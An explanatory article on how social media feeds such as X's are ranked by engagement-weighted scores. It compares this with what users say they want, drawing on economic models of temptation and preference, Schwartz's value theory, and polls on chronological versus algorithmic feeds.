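# What users want from social media ranking algorithms, and how it differs from engagement optimisation

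## How feeds are ranked, and what engagement and values mean here

A social media feed is the ordered list of posts or videos that a platform such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook or X shows a user. On the large platforms, a ranking algorithm usually decides the order by scoring the posts a user could see and putting the highest-scoring ones at the top. The score is based mainly on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Engagement optimisation means ranking posts mainly by how much engagement the platform expects them to produce. The older alternative is the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows.

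When researchers ask them, adults and adolescents (people aged about 10 to 19) also say they want to learn something, stay safe, get accurate information, feel no worse afterwards, and have some say over what appears in their feeds. Some of what users want fits engagement goals. Few people click on posts that bore them, so a user who asks for personalisation, a feed fitted to their own interests, often wants what the company wants. Other wishes conflict with engagement, and researchers have looked for evidence of how strongly through surveys, workshops, experiments and audits (measurements, made from outside, of what a working ranking algorithm shows people).

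### From millions of posts to one list

Platforms rank posts because there are far more than any user can read. Lasser and Poechhacker (2025), in *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, put the output of Twitter (now X) at roughly 400 million posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred, or about one in a million. In the typical system they describe, the platform removes clearly illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, and collects a set of candidate posts. It then ranks the candidates and inserts advertisements between them.

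The candidates form the inventory, the pool of posts from which the platform builds one user's feed. In 2023 X collected about 1,500 posts for each request, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study that reconstructs the system X ran at the time. About half came from accounts the user followed. X found the rest by looking at communities of similar users and at who interacted with whom. The pool has since grown to a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026. In that code, X keeps 50 posts after scoring and shows the user 35.

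The gap between 50 and 35 exists because X, unlike the typical system, runs many of its checks for banned or unwanted content after ranking, so it needs extra posts to replace those it drops. The checks are looser for posts from accounts the user follows, which skip 26 of the rules that X applies to strangers' posts. A spam filter strict enough to catch nearly all spam will also remove some legitimate posts, and that mistake is worse when the user has chosen to follow the author. As a result, a post can appear in a follower's feed but be missing from everyone else's.

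Between collecting and checking comes the prediction. X describes its current predictor, Phoenix, as a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) based on Grok, the model of its sister company xAI. For each candidate, Phoenix estimates about sixty separate things. How likely is this user to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author? How likely to mute the author, or report the post? How many seconds will they spend looking at it? The system then combines the estimates into one number:

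score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a given action on this post, and each w is the weight the company gives that action, which is negative for unwelcome actions. For viewing time, p is a number of seconds. The company sorts the candidate posts by score, then makes some adjustments to produce the feed.

A model learns the probability in each term from past behaviour, but someone at the company chose the weight, which is a constant in a configuration file. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* focuses on the weighting step because a platform can change it easily. That step is also the obvious place to include something other than engagement.

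### What X has published about its weights

Outsiders can discuss X's ranking weights because the company has released them in instalments, starting in March 2023. Elon Musk, the owner, promised then that any interested person could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", as quoted in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports how Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, read the weights. By his reading, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75.

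PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X published a new system built on Grok in January 2026, and that Musk pledged an update every four weeks. X disclosed more on 13 August. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes the company's aim of letting people work out for themselves "why they see particular content". The public code grew to 10 or 15 times its earlier size and added the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

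In that release, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −234 for a report and 0.004 for each second of viewing. The blogger read the code with the help of an AI model, but Antipov (2026), in the press article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, also put a copied link at 40 times a like.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action. The number of likes or reports a post already has does not enter this formula, so the claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is wrong. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for them to matter. If the model predicts a one in a thousand chance of a report, the score falls by 0.234, which a 47 per cent chance of a like would offset.

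X then adjusts the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third about 44 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. X can also raise one post from a little-known author to around fifteenth place to give it a chance of being seen. Finally, it spreads similar posts apart. These are small editorial policies applied on top of the engagement score, and they favour variety, accounts the user follows and newcomers.

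The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out in 2023 that platforms often adjust the weights, and that X's file had already changed once since its release. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from late 2026, the user Mick follows the weight on a tap of "not interested" from −43.2 in August through three intermediate values to −55.72. A change in one weight means little unless it is compared with the others. The weight on a like had meanwhile risen to 0.708, so the penalty equalled about 79 likes, compared with 86 in August if the two August figures come from the same version.

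How much the code reveals about the feed is debatable. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment on one of the releases before August, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that publishing part of the system would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts remained unclear. The August release addresses some of that concern. However, the weights show only how X uses a prediction, not why Phoenix predicts that a given teenager will reply to a given clip, which depends on what the model has learned.

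### Five posts ranked by engagement

Suppose any of five posts could appear at the top of a student's feed: a friend's news that she has passed her driving test, a physics explainer, an angry political clip, an extreme diet video and a comedy clip. The example below uses four of X's weights from August 2026 (like 0.5, reply 5, copied link 20, report −234) with made-up probabilities, and leaves out the other fifty-odd predictions.

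| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 30% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Angry political clip | 12% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.73 |
| Extreme diet video | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.57 |
| Friend's news | 30% | 6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Physics explainer | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.30 |

The political clip gets 0.06 for likes, 0.60 for replies and 0.30 for copied links, minus 0.234 for reports, for a total of 0.726. Without the deduction for reports, it would score 0.96 and lead the feed, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report puts the comedy clip ahead of it.

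The student is as likely to like the friend's news as the comedy clip, and twice as likely to reply to it. The news comes fourth because copied links carry the largest positive weight here, and hardly anyone copies the link to a post about a friend's driving test. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X changed its code in July 2026 to favour posts from people who follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20 for an original post by such a mutual contact. If the student and the friend follow each other, the friend's score becomes 0.15 + 1.20 + 0.02, or 1.37, and her news moves from fourth place to first, although the student's tastes have not changed. Because the boost depends on the predicted reply, it does almost nothing for a friend whose news the student would enjoy reading but not answer.

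No column in the table records whether the diet video is dangerous or whether the physics is right. Reports come closest, but a viewer has to object strongly enough to file one. Scores for qualities like these could be used in the same kind of sum, and experiments that have tried this produced feeds in quite a different order.

### Why companies aim at time and return visits

Most large platforms charge users nothing and sell advertising. They can show more advertisements when people scroll for longer and come back more often. Lasser and Poechhacker describe the commercial goal as keeping people entertained so that they use the platform, and see advertisements, as much as possible.

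That goal doesn't help a platform decide whether to rank the comedy clip above the physics explainer. A user's decision to return next week depends on hundreds of posts and on much that happens away from the screen, and the company learns of it a week late. A like, by contrast, arrives within seconds and is tied to one post. According to Lasser and Poechhacker, platforms rely on engagement because likes and shares predict fairly well how long a user will stay and whether they will return. Engagement is therefore a proxy for time spent and return visits, which are themselves proxies for revenue. Establishing which internal targets platforms have set, and how those have changed, requires evidence from their own tests and documents.

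Engagement ranking also helps users find posts that match their interests, a benefit its critics sometimes overlook. Because it learns from behaviour, it can pick one post in a million for users who would never fill in a form about their interests. It can find the three people on the platform who explain a rare guitar tuning well, for example. It requires no effort from users and follows their interests as they change. However, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a feed built from such signals is not neutral but leans towards enjoyment and novelty, because posts that excite, surprise or provoke do well in it.

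### Stated preference and revealed preference

A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. Economists developed the idea to infer tastes from purchases, and engagement ranking applies it to clicks. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. If the student watches diet videos to the end three nights in a row, then tells an interviewer she would like to see fewer of them, her revealed preference is for diet videos and her stated preference is for fewer of them.

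Neither what people do nor what they say automatically shows what they really want. People watch things out of habit, and they give interviewers respectable answers. The two also overlap in practice. A tap on "not interested" is recorded behaviour, but it is also a way of telling the platform something. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy weight given to such taps because it let users teach the algorithm what they did not want, though it would have preferred more explicit controls. X's code also reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. A quality signal is any input to ranking other than engagement, such as a survey answer or a rating of a news source's reliability.

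### Three things people call values

A value is something a person considers important and wants the feed to serve. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use a similar definition from Batya Friedman's work on technology design, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". But studies of feeds use the word for different things, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

Some users' wishes are about content, such as more science, fewer fights, no diet videos, and news that is true. A ranking algorithm can act on these directly if it can identify the content. For example, it can give physics explainers a higher score so that they appear higher in the feed.

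Others are wishes about how the feed behaves. People want to control it, keep their data private, understand why a post appeared, or reach an end and stop scrolling. Reordering the student's five posts would not satisfy a wish to stop after ten minutes. That takes a different design, with settings, limits or a last page.

Values can also mean general life values, such as caring for others, security or success. Psychologists measure these with questionnaires that have no questions about social media. Using them to rank posts requires an assumption about which posts someone with a given value wants to see, and that assumption can be wrong. A person who values achievement highly may find a feed full of other people's achievements hard to bear. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that what people want to see may not match their personal values.

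### Schwartz's theory of basic values

For life values, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz treats values as broad standards for judging what is good or bad that apply across situations. Someone who values honesty, for example, cares about it with friends, colleagues and strangers alike. Attitudes and norms are tied more closely to their settings. The refined version of the theory has 19 values in four groups, and researchers use the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure how a person ranks the values.

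| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thought (forming one's own ideas); self-directed action (deciding for oneself what to do); stimulation (excitement and change); hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by society's standards); dominance (influence over others); resources (wealth and possessions); face (a good public image) |
| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; rule conformity (keeping to laws and duties); interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others); humility |
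| Self-transcendence | Caring (devotion to those close to one); dependability; universal concern (equality and justice for all); preservation of nature; tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a person who ranks tradition highly tends to rank conformity highly too. Groups of values on opposite sides conflict, as self-enhancement does with self-transcendence and openness to change does with conservation. The boundaries between groups are not sharp. For example, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues list humility under conservation in one place and count it with self-transcendence in another.

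The theory is attractive for ranking because its circle shows which values tend to conflict, which a plain list would not. This matters because a feed has a limited number of places near the top, so raising one kind of post lowers another. A designer can expect, for example, that a user who wants much more caring will often want less dominance. The designer can record both preferences as value weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each value raises or lowers a post's position.

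Posts do not fit the circle as neatly as people's motives do, however. In the student's feed, the comedy clip expresses hedonism and the physics explainer something like self-directed thought. The post about the friend's driving test is harder to classify. By itself it expresses achievement, but the student wants to see it because she cares about the friend. A system that scores only the text would place it on the wrong side of the circle.

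The 19 values also match some of the things users want from feeds better than others. Safety clearly corresponds to personal security, and education roughly corresponds to self-directed thought. Accuracy has no counterpart of its own, and neither does wellbeing, which is more a result of how life goes than a principle for judging it. The wish for control is related to self-directed action, but a post that celebrates independence doesn't give the student more control over her feed.

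## Theory: why what people click can differ from what they want

Engagement ranking treats revealed preferences as a good guide to what users want. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended that view in a Los Angeles court in February 2026, at a trial over whether Meta's platforms deliberately addict and harm children. He said his "basic assumption" was that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). When the plaintiff's lawyer asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive, Zuckerberg said he was not sure what to say to that and didn't think it applied.

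People use a product more when it is useful, but also when it is hard to put down. A company that records only use cannot tell the two apart. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024) describes a general fault of this kind in machine learning. A recommender system, for example, predicts clicks, while its designers hope it has identified preferences.

### Two selves in one session

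Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether to refill it, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Kleinberg and colleagues model each user in a social media session as having an impulsive self that reacts to the item on the screen and a reflective self that looks ahead. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. They also assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

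The user views one item after another, and four numbers describe the session:

- *v* is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to see more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

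A session has two phases. During the first, the reflective self still wants content. It loses interest with probability 1 − *q* after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. The items now bring no benefit, and each costs *W* in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

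items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects the net benefit to be negative. The platform can observe engagement but not net benefit. Moreishness increases engagement while reducing net benefit.

### When longer sessions help and when they hurt

Suppose *W* is 1, and the user starts with a feed that never hooks her. She wants five items on average, each worth 2.

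| Feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Better content | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 10 | 11 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.85 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With better content, the user views ten items at a net benefit of 1.1 each, or 11 in total. With the very moreish feed, she gains 5 from the five items she wanted and loses 4 on the four she didn't, leaving a net benefit of 1. The platform records almost as large an increase in viewing with the moreish feed (from five items to nine) as with better content (from five to ten), even though her benefit falls from 5 to 1 with the moreish feed and rises from 5 to 11 with better content.

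If the platform keeps going until *p* reaches five sixths, as in the last row, the session reaches ten items and the net benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user does better by staying away, so her viewing drops to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who quit a platform "cold turkey" are often among its heaviest users. A team that raised moreishness in small steps would see viewing rise with each step until the user suddenly left.

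Removing all moreish content would also be a mistake, because content that is hard to put down can be good. Suppose an item's benefit rises with its pull, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. The user's net benefit then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 when *p* is 0.55, with a session of roughly six items. A platform that maximises engagement would raise *p* to about 0.90, where the user views 14 or 15 items and gains nothing overall.

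Engagement can also mislead when content is padded, even if nothing hooks the user. Five physics clips worth 3 each give a net benefit of 10. If a creator stretches the same lesson to ten clips worth 1.5 each, viewing doubles but the net benefit falls to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer with less valuable items. They also prove that if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best feed they could have.

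The model leaves out habit, so what the student watched yesterday has no effect on what she wants today. It also assumes she can estimate in advance how a visit will turn out.

The student might avoid the problem by training the feed herself, but this takes foresight. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies users who choose whether to open an item but not how long they then spend on it. Suppose the student spends ten minutes on a tempting clip and four on a useful one. Even if she opens every useful clip, she has to turn down more than 60 per cent of the tempting ones before useful clips yield more viewing time. Each refusal gives up some pleasure now for a better feed later, so the effort is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The rest end up with the feed that suits the platform. Shirali finds that users need much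 less foresight if they can signal their preferences through a small extra effort, such as a click that brings no direct reward. This is an argument for "not interested" buttons, provided that the platform acts on them.

### Mild and intense enjoyment look the same

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar find a gap between engagement and benefit among users with perfect self-control, who always pick the best option available. The platform in their model can observe that a user chose something, but not how much she enjoyed it.

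The platform shows two items at a time, and the user takes one or does something else. A popular item is worth 1 on average to everyone. A niche item is worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few, averaging zero across all users. If one user in a hundred is a fan, for example, it is worth 99 to that fan.

When both items are popular, users choose one of them about 84 per cent of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, this falls to about 76 per cent for non-fans. When fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement therefore never shows niche items, so it never finds out who the fans are. Engagement ranking can serve fans of a rare guitar tuning very well, but only after it has shown them a first clip.

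Besbes and colleagues propose starting every user with one item of each kind. If a user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan, the platform switches to popular items only. Most users reveal this in the first round, so the trial loses little engagement. For a platform that counts each future round as worth 1 per cent less than the one before, engagement falls by 0.12 per cent and average benefit rises by 53.4 per cent. For a platform that counts only the present round, engagement falls by 10.6 per cent and average benefit rises by 29.3 per cent.

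The 53 per cent depends heavily on how the model defines a fan. It assumes that the fewer fans there are, the more each one enjoys the niche items. Nearly all the gain goes to fans, and everyone else is slightly worse off during the trial. If fans liked niche items only twice as much as other people like popular ones, the average would hardly change. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less extreme tastes and a platform that starts with no information about those tastes. The pattern held when few users liked the niche items, though not in every case. The finding that a platform can lose very little by briefly trying something unusual is more dependable than the 53 per cent figure.

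### Feedback between ranking and behaviour

Whether users click on a post also depends on where the platform put it. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a platform that ranks news by popularity, with users who click mostly on what they see first. In the model, the news is about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Users' initial opinions and the claims in the news items both cluster around the truth, with fewer at the extremes.

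Users arrive one at a time. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + *η*, where *η* (eta) is the extra weight the platform gives to likes and shares. Most users prefer items from their own side of the question. They like or share only items close to their own opinion, and people with extreme opinions do so more often. Users are also more likely to click items higher in the list. If each step up makes a click 1.2 times as likely, the first item gets about five times as many clicks as an identical item in tenth place.

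When *η* is low, clicks gather near the truth, where most of the items are. When *η* is high, frequent sharing by people with extreme opinions pushes extreme items up the list, and moderate users then click on them because they are at the top. This happens even though neither the platform nor any user in the model is trying to mislead anyone. When Germano and colleagues raised *η* from 0 to 100 in a simulation, the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked rose from 2.4 to 3.6, the gap between what the two sides read rose from 1.8 to 2.8, and engagement also rose.

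The result reverses if people with moderate and extreme opinions are equally likely to share. A higher *η* then draws clicks towards the truth and still raises engagement. Germano and colleagues cite Facebook data in which shares of political news are concentrated at the two extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment are not. The same weight could therefore be harmless for the comedy clip but harmful for the political one. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each like or share, perhaps only on subjects such as politics and health. In an extension of the model, personalisation raises engagement and polarisation but has little effect on misinformation.

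They also compared surveys from Italy and the United States before and after 2018, when Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions. People who relied on the internet for political information became more likely to report extreme positions, relative to people who did not. That fits the model, although the two groups may have been moving apart for other reasons.

X's formula does not count the likes and shares a post already has, so this feedback could affect X's feed only indirectly, through the past behaviour that its predictor learns from.

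### Values that concern other people

In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023) argue that even a good measure of what is good for the user would leave out what is good for everyone else. They argue that feeds mainly serve personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation, which all belong to the openness-to-change part of Schwartz's circle of values. Platforms make some corrections, such as surveying users about clickbait and removing posts that break the rules, but they judge changes to the ranking chiefly by how often people come back. Bernstein and colleagues warn that this focus on the individual can silence or marginalise people and threaten democracy.

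Clicks are especially poor evidence about these wider concerns. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) points out that a person may want public debate to support democracy, yet no single click would express that wish. The student might prefer a platform where everyone saw fewer angry political clips, but skipping one herself does almost nothing to achieve that, so she may as well watch it.

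Bernstein and colleagues propose turning measures that social scientists have already tested into instructions for an AI model that rates posts. Under one such instruction, the model rates how strongly a message supports violence against political opponents on a scale from 1 to 3. The platform can then use the rating in its ranking.

Bernstein and colleagues raise serious objections to their own plan. Someone has to choose the values, and it is unclear why that should be a chief executive. Demoting likely disinformation may also demote material that some people trust and want to read. Engagement ranking can help members of marginalised groups find one another, though it also makes it easier for people who harass those groups to gain attention. They consider it unsettled whether engagement ranking empowers or harms society.

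### The case for trusting behaviour

All these arguments rely on some standard other than behaviour, and the obvious candidate, what people say they want, has serious weaknesses. The student gives up nothing by telling an interviewer that she wants more physics and fewer diet videos, and the answer makes her look sensible. Watching a video takes time she could have spent on something else, so her behaviour reflects a real trade-off, which most survey answers do not. A user who says that accuracy matters has not said how much comedy she would give up for it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how users weigh such values against one another.

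Sincere answers about what people want can also be unrealistic. One of the three researchers who wrote *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) joined Netflix when it still sent DVDs by post. The researcher first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later, finally seeing it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. A feed built from people's best intentions could fail because users would leave it for something more tempting, and they might end up worse off than with a feed that made some concessions to temptation.

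Anwar and colleagues therefore distinguish an item's lasting worth, which they call enrichment, from its immediate pull, which they call temptation. In their model, both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards. They assume enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because rating involves more reflection. If that assumption is wrong, ratings are no better a guide than clicks. They add that their results apply better to YouTube and Netflix than to social feeds, where a user has often consumed a post almost as soon as it appears.

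Some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) draws on psychological research to argue this, and describes a lawyer who discovers, only when a colleague asks about her career, that she would rather paint. If so, a differently worded question might create a different preference. People also leave out some of their interests when asked to list them. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), the news interests that 698 users had listed included their most-clicked category in 77 per cent of cases, but covered little of the range of what they read.

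A critic can also object that the theory is paternalistic, and reject Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective self is the real one. Someone who planned to study but spent the evening laughing at comedy clips may be glad of it the next day. Her plan may have come from guilt, or from her parents. A company that overrides her choices in the name of her true self takes on a lot of power, and she can do little to prove it wrong. The objection is weaker for a 12-year-old than for an adult, because adults already limit children's choices in other parts of life.

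One reply is to ask people which influences on their tastes they accept. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a system that learned this could respect users' autonomy, since people often consent to having their tastes changed. The user would then decide whether to override an impulse. However, the platform would need a reliable way to learn these wishes, and if it asked users directly, the doubts about stated preferences would apply again.

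Defenders of ranking by behaviour can also point to benefits. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left people substantially better off than a single bestseller list, though the gains were uneven. The experiment measured consumer surplus, which economists normally infer from people's choices, so it cannot show whether those choices were good ones.

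A more promising standard is what *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* calls considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, a wider range of options and enough self-control. Clicks and survey answers are both imperfect evidence of these preferences. Clicks are probably better evidence of which of two comedy clips the student will enjoy, since she has seen many such clips and neither does her much harm. They are weaker evidence when content is hard to put down, when its effects come later or fall on other people, or when the platform has never shown her the alternative.

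### Telling a lapse from an insincere answer

A student who asks for fewer diet videos but keeps watching them may really want fewer and lack the self-control to stop, or she may have said what she thought the interviewer wanted to hear. Experiments and audits have measured gaps between what users say they want and what their feeds show, but either explanation could produce such a gap. Asking her whether she regrets the time would not settle the question, because that answer might be insincere too.

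Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of behaviour that a platform could examine instead. Applied to the student, the two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What the platform does | If her self-control lapses | If her answer was insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts a pause between diet videos | She often leaves at the pause | She usually carries on watching |
| Offers a filter for diet videos | She turns it on and keeps it | She declines it |
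| Shows more diet videos | She opens the app less often but stays longer | She opens it at least as often |

Offering the user the filter is probably the most informative test of what she wants, if the platform designs it well. The offer has to be private, or she might accept it to impress a parent or a researcher. It should come when she isn't already watching. Switching the filter off should take a day, so that she can't undo her choice in a moment of temptation.

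Even then, a refusal would not prove that she was insincere. In the model, the reflective self foresees its lapses, but people who underestimate their own weakness see no need for a filter. She might also turn the filter on, find the new feed dull, and calmly cancel the filter a week later. In that case she meant what she said but was wrong about what she would enjoy, like the subscriber who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*.

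## Surveys of what adults and young people want from feeds

In a YouGov poll that was in the news by August 2026, 46 per cent of Americans preferred a chronological feed and 26 per cent an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest social media users, 44 per cent preferred the algorithm and 38 per cent the chronological feed (*Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*).

Chronological order also came first in earlier polls by YouGov, a polling company. In YouGov's *Social Media Preferences* (2023), 1,000 adult citizens chose how an ideal platform would display posts. Chronological order got 53 per cent and an algorithm 22 per cent. Another 8 per cent wanted an editorial team or an appointed user to pick the posts, and 17 per cent weren't sure. When YouGov polled 1,156 people in January 2025, chronological order got 51 per cent and an algorithm 24 per cent. YouGov draws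 its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys, and weights their answers to match the adult population. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the change between 2023 and 2025 could be due to chance. The fall in chronological order's lead from 31 points in 2023 to 20 in 2026 is probably real, if the question stayed the same.

### Why the heaviest users lean the other way

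Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian news report on the poll, suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. A single poll can't show whether anyone's taste has changed. People who already liked the algorithm's choices may simply spend more time with them. The algorithm also has more data on someone who has watched thousands of clips than on someone who has watched fifty, so heavy users may be getting a better feed.

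Age could also explain the reversal, since young adults spend more time on social media and are more likely to prefer algorithmic feeds. In January 2025, YouGov found that under-30s preferred an algorithmic feed to a chronological one by 51 per cent to 30, while older adults preferred a chronological feed by 57 per cent to 16. It also found that 43 per cent of under-30s spent at least five hours a day on social media, compared with 13 per cent of older adults.

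A rough calculation shows how much age might explain. The poll's totals imply that under-30s were about 22 per cent of the weighted sample, which would make them nearly half of the people who spent five hours or more. If preference depended only on whether a person was under 30, people who spent that long would prefer the chronological feed by 44 per cent to 33, and the chronological lead would shrink from 27 points to 11.

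Age explains less if heavy use is defined more loosely. In YouGov's profile of American users, 28 per cent count as heavy users, and Gen Z (people born from about 1997) make up only 29 per cent of those. The same calculation then gives chronological feeds a lead of 49 to 26, close to the result for all adults. Splitting adults at 30 is crude, and finer age bands would probably explain more, but age is unlikely to account for the whole reversal.

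The reversal also does not show that heavy users are happy with how long they spend. YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies* surveyed 2,051 British adults in June 2026 and found that 46 per cent of social media users wanted to cut down, rising to 67 per cent of those who spent three hours a day or more. These are different people in a different country, but the two findings are compatible, because a student can think that the algorithm picks better clips than a chronological feed would and still wish she spent less time watching them.

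The American result is some evidence against the view that algorithmic feeds appeal only to impulse, because heavy users expressed this preference in a questionnaire, when no clip was tempting them to keep watching.

Heavy users, who like algorithms most, also carry more weight in the engagement data a company learns from than in a poll. A poll counts each person once, while engagement data include every view. In 2025, about 19 per cent of Americans said they spent five hours or more a day on social media. By respondents' own estimates, that group accounted for about two fifths of all the hours adults spent there.

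### "Algorithm" and "personalized recommendations"

People's answers also depend on how a pollster describes the feed. In 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 people to rate each of several features as good or bad for a platform to have. Of these people, 76 per cent rated chronological display as good, and 48 per cent said the same of algorithm-based display. Later in the questionnaire, 66 per cent approved of "personalized recommendations", 18 points more than for algorithm-based display.

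The two descriptions differed in more than the label. YouGov described the algorithm as considering a post's popularity and engagement as well as the user's interests and behaviour. The item on recommendations mentioned only interests and behaviour, and was about discovering content rather than ordering a feed. People may like a platform to know their tastes but dislike having popularity decide what they see. They may also just dislike the word "algorithm". The answers don't distinguish between these explanations because the label and the description changed together.

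The ratings also show that many people would accept either kind of feed. With 76 per cent rating one as good and 48 per cent the other, at least 24 per cent of respondents rated both as good. Those among them who chose the chronological feed preferred it to another feed they also rated as good. The format of the question also affected the answers. Although 66 per cent rated personalised recommendations as good, only 38 per cent ticked them when asked which discovery tools they would want on an ideal platform.

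YouGov defined a chronological feed as one with the newest posts first. It did not mention that such a feed favours accounts that post constantly, or that a friend's post from the morning may be far down the list by evening. Someone who picks it in a poll may not have considered these drawbacks, and only an experiment can show whether people are happier once they use such a feed.

### What people think should spread

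Americans agree much more about what should spread on social media in general. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues surveyed 511 people chosen to match the US population by age, gender and race or ethnicity. They asked which kinds of content are likely to go viral and which should.

Respondents thought divisive posts, moral outrage, negative and emotionally arousing content, and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but were unlikely to. Their answers were only weakly related to political orientation, social media use and demographics. People seem to be right about at least some of what spreads. In an interview in the Association for Psychological Science's *Guilty as Charged*, Steve Rathje described earlier research on Facebook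 and Twitter posts, which found that hostility towards the other side predicted how widely a post spread.

Part of this consensus comes from the labels surveys use. Few people would say that misinformation should go viral, but they disagree about what counts as misinformation and who should deal with it. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 61 per cent of Americans, including 80 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, thought that platforms had a duty to stop their users spreading falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to call political bias among fact-checkers a very serious problem, by 45 per cent to 29. To rank accurate posts higher, a platform needs someone to judge accuracy, and many people who want accuracy may not trust the judge.

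The survey is also about what everyone should see, which may differ from what respondents want for themselves. A person can think the country would be better off with less outrage and still enjoy an angry clip about a politician they dislike.

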